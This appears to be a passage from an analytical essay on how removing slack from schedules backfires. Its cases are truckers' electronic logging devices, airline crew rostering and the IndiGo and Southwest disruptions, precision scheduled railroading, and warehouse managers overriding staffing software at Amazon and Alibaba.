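There is better evidence on driving from long-distance trucking, where the US government began to enforce an existing safety limit more strictly. Truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. They used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to hide extra driving. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The government expected this to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

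The rule made the limit harder to evade without changing what drivers had to deliver or how they earned their pay. In *‘Data Driven’ Review*, on Karen Levy's book about the devices, the economist and historian Marc Levinson notes that the limits themselves stayed the same. Many truckers earn money only while the truck is moving. Suppose a driver has to cover 600 miles within the 14-hour window. After a 3-hour wait to load at a warehouse, the driver has to average 55 miles an hour for the remaining 11 hours. If the wait takes 5 hours, the average rises to 67. With a paper log, the driver could have recorded a shorter wait and kept driving at 55 after the 14 hours were up.

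Scott, Balthrop and Miller studied the results in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). They used millions of roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. Many large carriers had installed similar devices before the rule, so the researchers could compare them with small carriers that had to install devices to comply.

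*Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations of the hours limits fell by about 36 percent soon after the rule began, and by more than 50 percent once strict enforcement started in April 2018. But speeding and other unsafe driving increased, especially among small carriers. Scott told FreightWaves that the rule had reduced drivers' productivity, so they had to try to work faster.

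Crashes did not clearly fall after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose 11.6 percent among independent owner-operators and 9 percent among carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. Nationally, however, trucks had 1,717 crashes a week before the mandate, 1,912 during the first months of light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement, according to The Truckers Report's *Whoops, ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents, Unsafe Driving Behavior, Says Report*. Light enforcement fell mostly in winter, which may explain much of the temporary rise.

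The evidence therefore more safely supports the conclusion that the expected reduction did not appear than the conclusion that the devices caused more crashes. The study also covers less than a year under the rule, and drivers and customers may have adapted since. Fatal truck crashes per mile were 5.4 percent higher in 2020 than in 2016, FreightWaves reports, but many other things changed in those years, including traffic during the pandemic, so the increase does not establish whether the devices affected crashes.

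The finding on speeding is still a warning for other limits on hours. Meituan's 12-hour logout reduces fatigue only if riders don't ride faster to earn the same money in less time. Part of the pressure on truckers comes from warehouses that keep them waiting without paying for it. Requiring warehouses to pay drivers for long waits would make up some of the lost income and give warehouses a reason to load trucks sooner.

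## Airlines and railroads with too little in reserve

A trucker who is running out of legal hours can speed, but a pilot can gain a few minutes at most. Once the crew reaches its duty limit, the flight has to wait for another crew. Strict rest rules therefore stop an airline from absorbing delays by overworking its pilots. Unless it has some other buffer, such as reserve crews or longer gaps between flights, passengers wait or don't travel at all.

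### How an airline schedules its crews

After an airline sets its timetable and assigns aircraft to flights, it joins the flights into pairings. A pairing is a sequence of flights for one crew that starts and ends at the crew's home base, lasts one to about five days, and includes the legally required rest. The software searches for the set of pairings that covers every flight exactly once at the lowest cost in pay and hotels. The problem resembles Dantzig's choice of shifts, with flights in place of time intervals, but a large airline has far too many legal pairings for a computer to list. The program therefore starts with a small set and adds a pairing only if it could lower the total cost.

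In the second stage, the airline assigns the pairings to individual pilots, working around their leave, training and requests. Some pilots get reserve duty instead, which means waiting at home or at the airport in case the airline needs them.

Limits on duty and rest are constraints in both stages. A duty that ends one minute before the limit is as legal as one that ends two hours before it, and it is usually cheaper because the crew spends more of its paid time flying. A program that minimizes planned cost will therefore tend to produce duties that end close to the limit.

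### How a delay spreads

Take an aircraft that makes three flights in a day and needs at least 30 minutes on the ground between them. If a flight is late, the next one is late by

next delay = max(0, delay − (planned ground time − 30 minutes))

Suppose the first flight is 45 minutes late. A second crew, which has already spent most of its day on other aircraft, takes over for the third flight. That crew will exceed its duty limit if the third flight leaves more than 30 minutes late.

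| | 50 minutes planned on the ground | 35 minutes planned on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 45 minutes late | 45 minutes late |
| Second flight | 25 minutes late | 40 minutes late |
| Third flight | 5 minutes late | 35 minutes late, so the crew cannot fly it |

With the shorter stops, the third flight needs a reserve crew. If there isn't one, the airline cancels the flight, and the next morning both the aircraft and the crew are in the wrong city. The longer stops prevent this but take 30 minutes of each aircraft's day. In a fleet of 40, that is 20 hours, roughly the daily work of two aircraft.

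Reserve crews are expensive for the same reason. Suppose 40 crews start work at an airport each day and each has a 5 percent chance of needing a replacement. The airport needs two replacements on an average day, but with two reserve crews it would run short on 32 percent of days. With four, it would run short on 5 percent. These figures assume that crews drop out independently of one another, which is roughly true of illness, but a snowstorm can delay all 40 at once.

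### Paying for buffers in advance

Planners use robust scheduling to find a plan that still works reasonably well when flights run late. One approach adds the expected cost of delays to the objective. Another requires the plan to stay workable even if a chosen number of flights take as long as they plausibly could. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who developed a well-known version of the second approach, called the resulting increase in planned cost the "price of robustness".

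Suppose the cheapest crew plan costs $1 million a week, and disruptions add an average of $150,000. A plan with more reserves costs $1.02 million but cuts the average cost of disruptions to $90,000. The price of robustness is $20,000, or 2 percent, and the airline saves $40,000 a week overall. A manager whose budget includes only planned crew costs would see the better plan as $20,000 over budget.

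In 2002 Matthias Ehrgott and David Ryan tested the trade-off between cost and robustness with data from a domestic airline. Their program penalized flight sequences in which a crew had to change aircraft with little time to spare, since a delay to the first aircraft could then spread to the second. Keeping a crew on the same aircraft avoids this and often costs little. They found that schedules costing slightly more were considerably more robust.

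Planners can estimate the cost of disruptions by running each schedule against the same set of past delays, but rare disasters are harder to value this way. Suppose the extra $20,000 a week for the reserve only prevents a collapse that would cost $50 million. The reserve is worth paying for if such a collapse would otherwise happen more than once in 48 years. Three years of past delays would probably include no such collapse, so a program that relied on them would treat the reserve as waste.

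### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo carries about two-thirds of India's domestic passengers. In January 2024 the country's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), issued stricter rules on pilots' rest. It then put them on hold, and they became mandatory only after pilots' associations went to court, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo crisis reveals why India's new air safety rules are vital*.

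Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA's FDTL Rules* explains the two phases. From July 1, 2025, pilots had to get 48 consecutive hours of rest a week instead of 36, and airlines coped without much trouble. From November 1, pilots could make only two landings between midnight and 6 a.m. in each roster period and work no more than two nights in a row. The previous limit was six night landings, according to Krishnan's *IndiGo crisis clouds India's aviation ambitions* (2025), and IndiGo relied heavily on night flights.

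IndiGo needed 2,186 Airbus captains in October and 2,422 in November, but it had 2,357, according to AFM's *Major Indian carrier requests FDTL flexibility to manage pilot availability* (2025). Some of the increase may have come from the larger winter timetable, which began at about the same time. IndiGo was short by 65 captains, less than 3 percent of the number it needed.

The cancellations were far out of proportion to that shortage. IndiGo had been running about 2,300 flights a day but managed only 706 on December 5, according to the aviation minister's statement to parliament (Naidu, *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, 2025). It canceled 2,507 flights between December 3 and 5 and delayed another 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. Krishnan reports that angry crowds assaulted ground staff, who had no part in planning the roster.

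A count of pilots would not have revealed the problem. According to the journalist Tripathi, an internal ministry document found that IndiGo had 4,575 pilots, 891 more than it needed. The document calculated the need as six captains and six first officers for each of 307 Airbus aircraft, or 3,684 pilots. AFM gives 4,575 as the number IndiGo needed and 4,511 as the number available, so somebody may have confused the two figures. Even 4,511 is well above 3,684, but a fixed ratio of pilots to aircraft takes no account of how many flights land at night, which the new rules limited.

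### The regulator's findings and the airline's account

The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026) reports that a four-member committee appointed by the DGCA, India's aviation regulator, named "over-optimisation of operations" as one of the primary causes of the disruptions. The others were poor preparation for the new rules, deficiencies in software support, and weaknesses in management and operational control. The committee criticized an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft and network resources", which had reduced the buffers in the roster.

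The DGCA also said, in a statement quoted in The Pioneer's *IndiGo has adequate pilots after February 10* (2026), that IndiGo planned crews' duties up to the legal limits. The airline also relied more on last-minute swaps of aircraft and on deadheading, which means flying crews as passengers to where their next flight begins. When flights run on time, both practices help an airline operate more flights with the same crews, but a delayed flight may also be carrying the crew for another one.

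According to these findings, the airline treated the duty limit as a target. The findings don't establish that the scheduling program malfunctioned, because a program that correctly finds the cheapest legal roster will also tend to leave no margin. An airline with no margin needs more crews immediately when the limits tighten. The software deficiencies may have been a separate problem, but the public accounts don't specify them.

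IndiGo at first blamed minor technical faults, winter timetable changes, bad weather, congestion and the new rules. In a press statement attached to InterGlobe Aviation's *Clarification on news item appearing in moneycontrol.com dated December 04, 2025* (2025), it said their combined effect "was not feasible to be anticipated". But when it asked the DGCA for relief from the rules, it acknowledged "misjudgment and planning gaps" and said it had underestimated how many crews it would need, according to Storyboard18's *IndiGo seeks DGCA exemption following 'misjudgment' in crew planning* (2025).

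The two accounts are partly compatible, because weather and congestion probably did start many of the delays, as they do every winter, and a roster with more margin would have absorbed more of them. But IndiGo had nearly two years' notice of the rules, and its rivals faced the same ones. Air India hired more pilots and updated its rostering software at least two weeks before the deadline, and the small carrier SpiceJet leased aircraft with foreign crews, Asia News Network reports. The comparison is not entirely fair, because IndiGo had more night flights to rearrange, but that also gave it a reason to start earlier.

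The committee's full report is confidential, according to Tripathi, so outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave each cause. The DGCA had an interest in the outcome, since it had accepted IndiGo's assurances that the airline was ready. The ministry also ordered an inquiry into the DGCA's conduct. Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* (2026) reports that the president of the Federation of Indian Pilots objected to the committee's concentration on three days, although the cancellations lasted from December 2 to 11.

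### What the shortage cost

The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees (about $2.4 million). Most of this was a penalty of 3 million rupees a day for the 68 days the airline broke the new rules, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). The airline also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the DGCA will release in stages as IndiGo improves its staffing, software and oversight. The regulator cautioned the chief executive, warned several other managers and had the head of the operations control center removed from that job.

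The daily penalty was about a tenth of one percent of IndiGo's average daily income that quarter. It covered almost exactly the period, up to February 10, in which the DGCA had exempted the airline from the new limits on night work. In effect, IndiGo paid a small daily fee to keep using its pilots under looser rules. The exemption got passengers moving again, but it brought back some of the fatigue that the rules were meant to remove. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* reports that a pilots' association objected that the regulator had promised in November to grant no such exemption for commercial reasons.

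The disruption cost much more than the fine. In InterGlobe Aviation's *IndiGo Third Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief put compensation, vouchers, hotels, meals and the fine at about 5.8 billion rupees. That is 89 million rupees, or roughly $1 million, for each of the 65 missing captains, far more than a captain earns in a year. A real buffer would have required more than 65 extra captains, but the total also excludes lost ticket sales. On the same call, an analyst asked twice how many pilots IndiGo would need to fly its full timetable, and the chief executive declined to give a number.

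By January IndiGo had 2,400 captains, 120 more than it needed. It had added only 43 since November. The number it needed had fallen by 142, to 2,280, after the DGCA cut the airline's winter timetable by 10 percent, so more than three-quarters of the improvement came from flying less. IndiGo also began to keep at least 15 percent of its crews on standby, according to The Federal's *IndiGo boosts pilot crew buffer as exemption from FDTL rules ends today* (2026).

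The airlines that had prepared gained little competitive advantage. IndiGo's share of the domestic market fell from 63.6 percent in November to 59.6 percent in December, but by August 2026 it was 66 percent, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). By then the chief executive had left, and a co-founder was arguing that the rest rules made Indian airlines less competitive. Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that the second phase of the rules was deferred after the crisis. In October 2026 the DGCA ruled out any easing from the following March, but pilots' groups were still asking it to restore the weekly rest provisions.

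### Southwest in December 2022

Southwest Airlines had a similar collapse three years earlier, though not because of a pilot shortage. Just before Christmas, a severe winter storm hit Denver and Chicago, where many of its crews were based. Other large US airlines mostly recovered within a few days, while Southwest kept canceling more than half its flights. According to Berger's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million* (2023), it canceled 16,900 flights in total and stranded more than two million travelers.

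The storm explains the first cancellations better than the later ones. Southwest's aircraft tend to fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub, so the canceled flights left crews scattered across the country. The program that reassigned crews could handle upcoming changes but not a large backlog of past cancellations. Southwest said it had enough staff going into the holidays, but it did not know where its crews were. Staff had to match crews to flights by hand, and pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone for hours to report their locations.

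The schedulers were a bottleneck because new cancellations arrived faster than they could deal with the old ones. In the queue described earlier, waits grow without limit once utilization reaches 100 percent. An airline can keep slack in its ability to recover as well as in its roster, for instance by having more software capacity and trained schedulers than it usually needs. De-icing trucks are also slack, since they stand idle most of the year.

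In February 2023, Southwest's chief operating officer told a Senate committee that the airline hadn't been resilient enough for such a winter storm. The next month, Southwest's own review with the consulting firm Oliver Wyman led to a plan for more winter equipment, better crew software and closer coordination between departments. The airline's slow recovery after the weather cleared is good evidence that its recovery system was at fault, even though a company has reason to blame problems it can fix by buying equipment. The slow recovery doesn't show how much a looser timetable would have helped. Longer gaps between flights would have absorbed some of the first delays, but probably not those from a storm that stopped work at two major airports.

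The US Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million, the department's largest penalty ever for breaking consumer protection law. The department found that the airline had failed to help stranded travelers, among other violations, according to NewsNation's *Southwest fined record $140M over 2022 holiday meltdown* (2023). Because the fine was for the treatment of passengers, it doesn't establish that the schedule was too tight.

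Only $35 million was a cash fine. Most of the rest was for compensating future passengers, which the department considered an incentive to avoid a repeat, according to Fortune (2023). Travelers get a voucher when a problem within Southwest's control makes them at least three hours late. The vouchers put a price on some of the passengers' lost time, so a schedule optimizer can include it as a cost. In December 2025 the department waived the last $11 million of the cash fine, citing the airline's better punctuality and its investment in operations.

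### Precision scheduled railroading

A freight railroad can cut its reserves more gradually than an airline because late freight doesn't leave passengers complaining to the staff. Precision scheduled railroading is the US industry's name for running fewer, longer trains with fewer workers and locomotives. This operating method uses optimization software to plan trips, locomotives and crews, but no single algorithm is responsible for it. The executive Hunter Harrison developed it at Illinois Central and two Canadian railroads, then brought it to CSX in 2017. Most other large US railroads soon adopted versions of it.

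Railroads often used to hold a train until they had enough cars to fill it. Harrison's method gives each car a planned trip and aims to run trains on a fixed timetable. Railroads combine different kinds of freight so that each train is long enough to be worth running, and they try to sort cars in yards less often. If this works, customers get steadier service and the railroad needs less equipment. Many of the savings come from having fewer people and machines.

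Investors judge railroads by their operating ratio, which is operating expenses divided by revenue. At CSX it fell from 69 percent in 2016 to 58 percent in 2019. A late delivery worsens the ratio only if it raises the railroad's costs or drives business away. Many customers have access to just one railroad, so the ratio leaves out much of the cost of poor service.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that employment at the seven largest freight railroads fell by about 28 percent between 2011 and 2021. Some of this reflected a decline in coal traffic. Longer trains also need fewer crews for the same freight, so a smaller workforce doesn't necessarily have less slack. Suppose a terminal has 30 engineers and runs 10 trains a day, so each engineer works a train every three days. If the railroad combines the freight into 8 trains, 24 engineers can keep the same interval. With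 only 20 engineers, the interval drops to two and a half days, and when five of them are sick, it drops to less than two.

Railroads laid off thousands of workers early in the pandemic. Many did not return when freight recovered, and training a new conductor takes months. In spring 2022 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads' service, held hearings on late and missed deliveries and required the four largest US railroads to submit recovery plans. That June it ordered Union Pacific to deliver corn to Foster Farms, a poultry producer that said it was running out of feed for millions of chickens. A labor shortage across the economy made hiring harder, but it did more damage to railroads that had no spare workers. Service also deteriorated at BNSF, which had never formally adopted precision scheduled railroading, so thin staffing seems to matter more than whether a railroad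 formally adopts that method.

### Attendance rules and the sick-leave dispute

Many train crews have no fixed schedule and must report for work within about two hours of a call. A railroad with few spare workers can cover its trains by requiring the others to be available more often. In February 2022, BNSF introduced a points system for this purpose. Workers started with 30 points, lost some whenever they were unavailable, and regained four by staying available for 14 days in a row. Those who ran out faced discipline. Unions representing 17,000 workers wanted to strike over the policy, but a federal judge blocked them.

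The rules became part of a national dispute over pay and time off. The unions' main complaint was the lack of paid sick days. A proposed agreement gave workers raises of 24 percent over five years but only one more paid day off, and four of the 12 unions rejected it. In December 2022 Congress imposed the agreement to prevent a strike. The House also voted for seven paid sick days, but the proposal got only 52 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

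Seven sick days are almost 3 percent of a 250-day working year, so a railroad would need about 3 percent more people to cover them. Without that reserve, workers who get sick have to come in anyway or risk discipline. In 2023 several railroads agreed with many of their unions to provide four paid sick days and let workers use up to three personal days as sick days. They did so within months of the dispute, which suggests that the cost had never been prohibitive.

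### Long trains and derailments

Using longer trains means fewer trains that could derail, but each one is harder to handle because the front may be climbing a hill while the back is still going down another. Peter Madsen and colleagues examined this trade-off in 2024 using US accident records from 2013 to 2022. They estimated that moving freight in 100-car trains instead of 50-car trains raises the odds of a derailment by 11 percent, even though it takes half as many trains. For 200-car trains, the increase was 24 percent.

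Each 100-car train must be about 2.2 times as likely to derail as a 50-car train to outweigh the smaller number of trains. Public records do not show how many trains of each length run, so the researchers inferred this from the lengths of trains in accidents whose likelihood should not depend on length. If longer trains are also more common on steep or badly maintained lines, some of the difference in risk comes from the track. The study also counts all derailments equally, regardless of severity.

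The Association of American Railroads points out that the rate of main-line accidents per mile has fallen by more than 40 percent since 2000. But most US railroads adopted precision scheduled railroading long after 2000, and better track and detectors account for some of the improvement. The usual measure, accidents per million train-miles, can be unfair to the railroads. If they carry the same freight in half as many trains and have a quarter fewer accidents, the rate rises by 50 percent. Accidents per ton-mile of freight would be a better measure for judging longer trains. The Government Accountability Office found the federal safety data inconclusive on whether precision scheduled railroading had made railroads less safe.

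The best-known recent derailment, in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, involved a train of about 150 cars, but investigators traced it to an overheated wheel bearing, so it is poor evidence against long trains in themselves. A 2024 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gave more weight to how railroads assemble mixed-freight trains. If heavy cars follow empty ones, braking can push the empty cars off the rails on a curve, and the forces grow with the length of the train. A railroad can reduce this risk without shortening its trains if it makes safe car order a constraint in its planning, but it then has to spend more time sorting cars in the yard.

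## When managers and workers override the software

A plan that removes slack saves money only if people follow it. A store manager who thinks the software has scheduled too few people can add someone, and a packer who dislikes the recommended box can use a bigger one. These departures from the software's recommendations, called overrides, are often the last way to put slack back into a tightly planned job, so an employer who wants the full savings has a reason to make them harder.

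### From advice to command

Suppose a warehouse program calculates that packing has two people too many and loading has two too few. The employer can make this result completely binding, not binding at all, or anything in between.

| What the software does | What a manager must do to keep the two packers | Latitude the manager loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the move | Nothing | Little, unless ignoring the advice later counts against them |
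| Makes the move by default | Cancel it in time | The option of ignoring the software while busy |
| Makes the move unless the manager gives a reason | Enter a reason that someone may check | Freedom to act on a hunch, or for a reason the employer does not accept |
| Enforces the move | Persuade someone to switch the system off | The decision itself |

Defaults become harder to override when they recur often. A program that rechecks staffing every three minutes can propose moves 20 times an hour. If canceling each one takes 30 seconds, a manager who disagrees with all of them has to spend ten minutes of every hour canceling them, and will probably let some through.

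Asking managers why they overrode the software can help its designers learn what the program lacks, but the form may not list the real reason. If the menu includes a late truck and a broken conveyor but not tired staff, a manager who wants to spare the staff must either follow the software or enter a false reason. It will then look from the records as if fatigue never justified an override.

An employer can also enforce only part of a plan, for instance by letting managers depart from it by no more than two workers. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested selective enforcement in pricing at the online fashion retailer Zalando. In an experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, they blocked some of the price changes staff proposed, choosing only from those with worse predicted results than the rest.

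Enforcing the software's decisions without exception also has risks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes an unsupervised pricing program that offered a textbook for $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. A person with the power to intervene would have noticed either mistake at once.

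Workers also lose leeway when their manager does. A loader with a sore wrist can ask a supervisor for an hour of lighter work, but the supervisor can agree only if the system allows it. Restricting managers through software can, however, protect workers from them, as when Gap's software blocked on-call shifts.

### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon's managers once used Excel and their own judgment to decide how many people each station needed. Starting around 2014, the company flew its best spreadsheet users to Seattle and had engineers turn their methods into a program called AutoFlow, as Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021. In spring 2019, executives told managers at the flagship warehouse in Kent, Washington, to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes. Managers could still override the program if they saw something go wrong, but they were supposed to leave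 it alone most of the time.

Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, remembered the message as "let the train run into the wall" and learn from the crash. He thought his team would have done better than the software. At first, AutoFlow sent workers to new stations after modest changes in demand, then back a couple of hours later. It improved with time, so some complaints about a new staffing program may reflect faults that its designers will fix.

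In 2026 Amazon was testing a faster tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes the tool, summarizing a June report by Business Insider. The pilot covered the area where workers load packages into outgoing carts. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes both figures, saying they come from hypothetical models rather than measured productivity.

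Dividing the projected savings by the projected reduction in hours gives about $28 an hour. That is a plausible hourly cost for warehouse labor, so the savings appear to come almost entirely from paying for fewer hours. At 2,000 hours a year per employee, the reduction would equal the work of nearly 3,500 full-time employees.

Moving workers between areas can save some hours without making anyone work harder, because areas that share spare workers need fewer of them. Suppose four areas each need 20 workers on average, with a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier staffing example. To have enough people on 80 percent of shifts, each area must keep 3.4 spare workers, or about 13.5 in total. If workers can move freely, the building can meet its total need equally often with about 6.7 spare workers, because one area is often busy while another is quiet.

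This assumes that everyone can do every job equally well, moving takes no time, and demand in each area is independent of the others. On Prime Day all four areas are busy at once, and none has workers to lend. Sharing also fails if managers hold on to their spare people. Keeping two extra workers makes sense for one area, but leaves the building with fewer people to send where they are needed.

Frequent rechecking can also cause unnecessary moves, because demand varies proportionally more by chance over short periods. Suppose five people can each handle 12 packages every three minutes, and an average of 54 packages arrive in that time, enough work for four and a half people. If packages arrive independently, 48 or fewer will arrive in about 23 percent of these periods, and four people could handle them. A program that used only the latest three minutes would recommend removing someone four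 or five times an hour, even though average demand had not changed. Over a half hour, the arrival rate would be that low only about 0.5 percent of the time. Designers can avoid most of these moves by averaging over longer periods or by adding a penalty for each move to the program's objective.

### How Amazon's managers resisted

ITHome's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) ("Amazon's warehouse automation meets resistance") reports that some managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in volume. The article is based on a July 2026 report by Business Insider, which obtained planning documents and messages from an internal chat channel. Managers also wrote that the software took people away from urgent work and did not let them reassign idle workers. Some workers could not receive a new task while different systems synchronized. One manager said that the automatic moves left packages circling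 the building instead of going through the first time.

Managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to turn the automation off, and found other ways around it. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it. Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to maintain output, and others believed the work needed more people than the software recommended.

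One Amazon warehouse manager asked whether the software knew that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and weighs less than 100 pounds (Shopifreaks, *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, 2026). The manager was talking about output, but the same differences affect how hard the task would be on Henrietta's back. The remark also illustrates a danger of relying on managers, who may judge people by age and size instead of how well they do the job.

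According to ITHome, Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses used more staff than planned, exploited loopholes, and edited time records to hide hours. Hiding hours can make the next plan worse. If an area needs 100 hours to process a day's packages and its manager records ten of them elsewhere, the data will show only 90. A labor standard based on that data will leave the area ten hours short next time, giving the manager more reason to hide hours again.

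Amazon concluded that good recommendations were not enough. Its roadmap included limits on how far managers could depart from the software, and one of its measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual changes to staffing. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to a planning document quoted by Shopifreaks.

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the report was wrong, that it was testing the software at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that some of the quotations came from an early planning document. It also pointed out that only a few managers used the chat channel, which was meant to collect criticism of the pilot. The messages therefore help show what managers objected to, but are poor evidence of how many did. Amazon's statement that managers remain in charge during a pilot is consistent with a plan to restrict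 them later.

According to one of the documents, Amazon could not really measure the software's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, because when a manager keeps two people in packing, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had moved. But Amazon could learn this by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers override them on the others. Counting manual changes is a much worse measure, because the count falls just as much if managers stop correcting the software's mistakes as it does if the software improves.

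These reports document a loss of latitude but don't document injuries. The effect on workers' bodies could be good or bad. Moving from heavy lifting to scanning gives a worker some of the rest that job rotation is meant to provide, but moving to a busy line whenever their own slows down takes away the pauses between bursts of work.

### Private knowledge

Managers often justify overrides by saying they have information the software lacks. A field experiment at a car parts retailer supports that claim only for some products. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied what happened when merchants could override a program's decisions. On average, the overrides significantly reduced profit. The merchants did better than the program for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for products whose sales had leveled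 off or were declining.

When a product's sales are growing, the program has only a short sales history to learn from, but a merchant may know which car models are getting old enough to need the part. For a product that has sold steadily for ten years, most of what the merchant knows is already in the data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, an analysis of field data from a large retailer, found that managers could improve forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain.

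How far someone should override a program also depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose the software estimates that a shift needs 20 workers, with a standard error of 4, and the manager's own estimate is 25, with a standard error of 8. If their errors are independent, the manager's estimate should get a weight of

software's error² / (software's error² + manager's error²) = 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2

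so the best plan for the average need is 21 workers. The combined estimate has an error of about 3.6, less than either had alone. A manager who overrides all the way to 25 doubles the software's error, despite having useful information. But if the manager has just heard that a large delivery will arrive during the shift, their error may fall to 2. The weight then rises to 0.8 and the best estimate to 24.

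A program can take workers' knowledge into account if they have a way to enter it. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* describes an experiment at a company that stocks drink vending machines, where a program recommended which products to put in them. Workers were generally reluctant to follow its advice, but became more willing once it incorporated their own forecasts. This gives the employer a way to get more compliance without enforcement, but it only addresses disagreements about facts. It doesn't help workers who accept the forecast but find the resulting pace exhausting.

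### Using overrides to improve the program

At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program tells packers which box to use, which items to put in it and in what order, with the aim of filling the box as completely as possible. Packers depart from these instructions for a mixture of reasons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that they did so for 5.8 percent of packages, and that this made packing slower.

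Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviation from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the program lacks and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. An arrangement of items that fits the box on screen can take several attempts by hand, so a packer with more orders waiting may save time by starting with a larger box.

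The researchers changed the program but still let packers depart from its instructions. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new or old program. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

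Random assignment makes it likely that the new instructions caused the improvement. The gain for the whole warehouse must be smaller, because the improvement applies only to packages for which the program predicted a switch. If those were a tenth of the total and took the usual time to pack, overall packing time would fall by less than half a percent. Workers also still switched boxes for almost a quarter of the targeted packages, so the program did not account for all their reasons for wanting a larger box.

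Amazon's documents describe departures from the plan mainly as failures to comply, whereas Alibaba used them as data about what people can comfortably do. Alibaba's approach could also work for staffing. If managers add a loader on most wet Mondays, someone can find out why and add the extra person to the plan. This works only if managers make the change openly, and they have little reason to if each change lowers their score.

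### Habit and self-protection

Some overrides come only from habit. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that recommends when shops should reorder stock, found that store managers constantly postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. The study attributes departures like these to behavioral biases. Knowing that a product was about to sell out would be a good reason to order it early, but it would not explain routinely delaying other orders.

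People may ignore a program even when it gets good results. In a pilot at the clothing chain Zara, managers who followed a program's recommended clearance prices raised clearance revenue by almost 6 percent, according to IESE, a Spanish business school. After Zara introduced the program worldwide, managers started to ignore it.

Experience doesn't guarantee good overrides either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Bail judges have little in common with shift managers, but they too had training, experience and information that the algorithm lacked.

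A manager may also override the software to protect their own position. At Amazon, an area manager who is held responsible for late packages has a strong reason to keep two spare people, particularly if other areas bear most of the cost. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers' changes could harm performance when managers were influenced by pressure from other people or badly aligned incentives. An employer can change the incentive, for example by judging managers on the whole building's results, and still let them override the software.

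Each reason for overriding the software produces a different pattern. Overrides based on private knowledge should cluster around unusual events and include both adding and cutting staff, since a manager sometimes learns that a shift will be quieter than forecast. Habitual overrides should look much the same whatever the circumstances. Self-protective overrides should mostly add staff and become more common when the manager's own results are under scrutiny.

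Managers who want to spare their staff a punishing shift and managers who want to protect themselves will both mostly add people and rarely remove them, so we can't tell their motives from the direction of the changes. Concern for workers and self-protection also often coincide. For example, a manager who keeps a spare packer to avoid missing a target may also let everyone take their breaks.

### Why a protective override looks like an error

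Suppose *C*(*x*) is the cost that the employer counts for a plan *x*, and *U*(*x*) is the uncounted cost to the staff. The software recommends the plan *x*\* that makes *C* as low as possible. Every other plan then satisfies

*C*(*x*) ≥ *C*(*x*\*)

An employer who scores overrides with the software's own forecast and objective will therefore never find one that helped. Yet an override reduces the total cost whenever

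*U*(*x*\*) − *U*(*x*) > *C*(*x*) − *C*(*x*\*)

that is, whenever it spares the staff more than it costs the employer. In the staffing example, the software recommends 20 workers, and a manager who raises the number to about 23.4 on average adds $21 a shift to the cost the employer counts. The change also removes $69 worth of strain. Over 300 shifts, the manager's record would show $6,300 of waste and none of the $20,700 of strain that the staff avoided.

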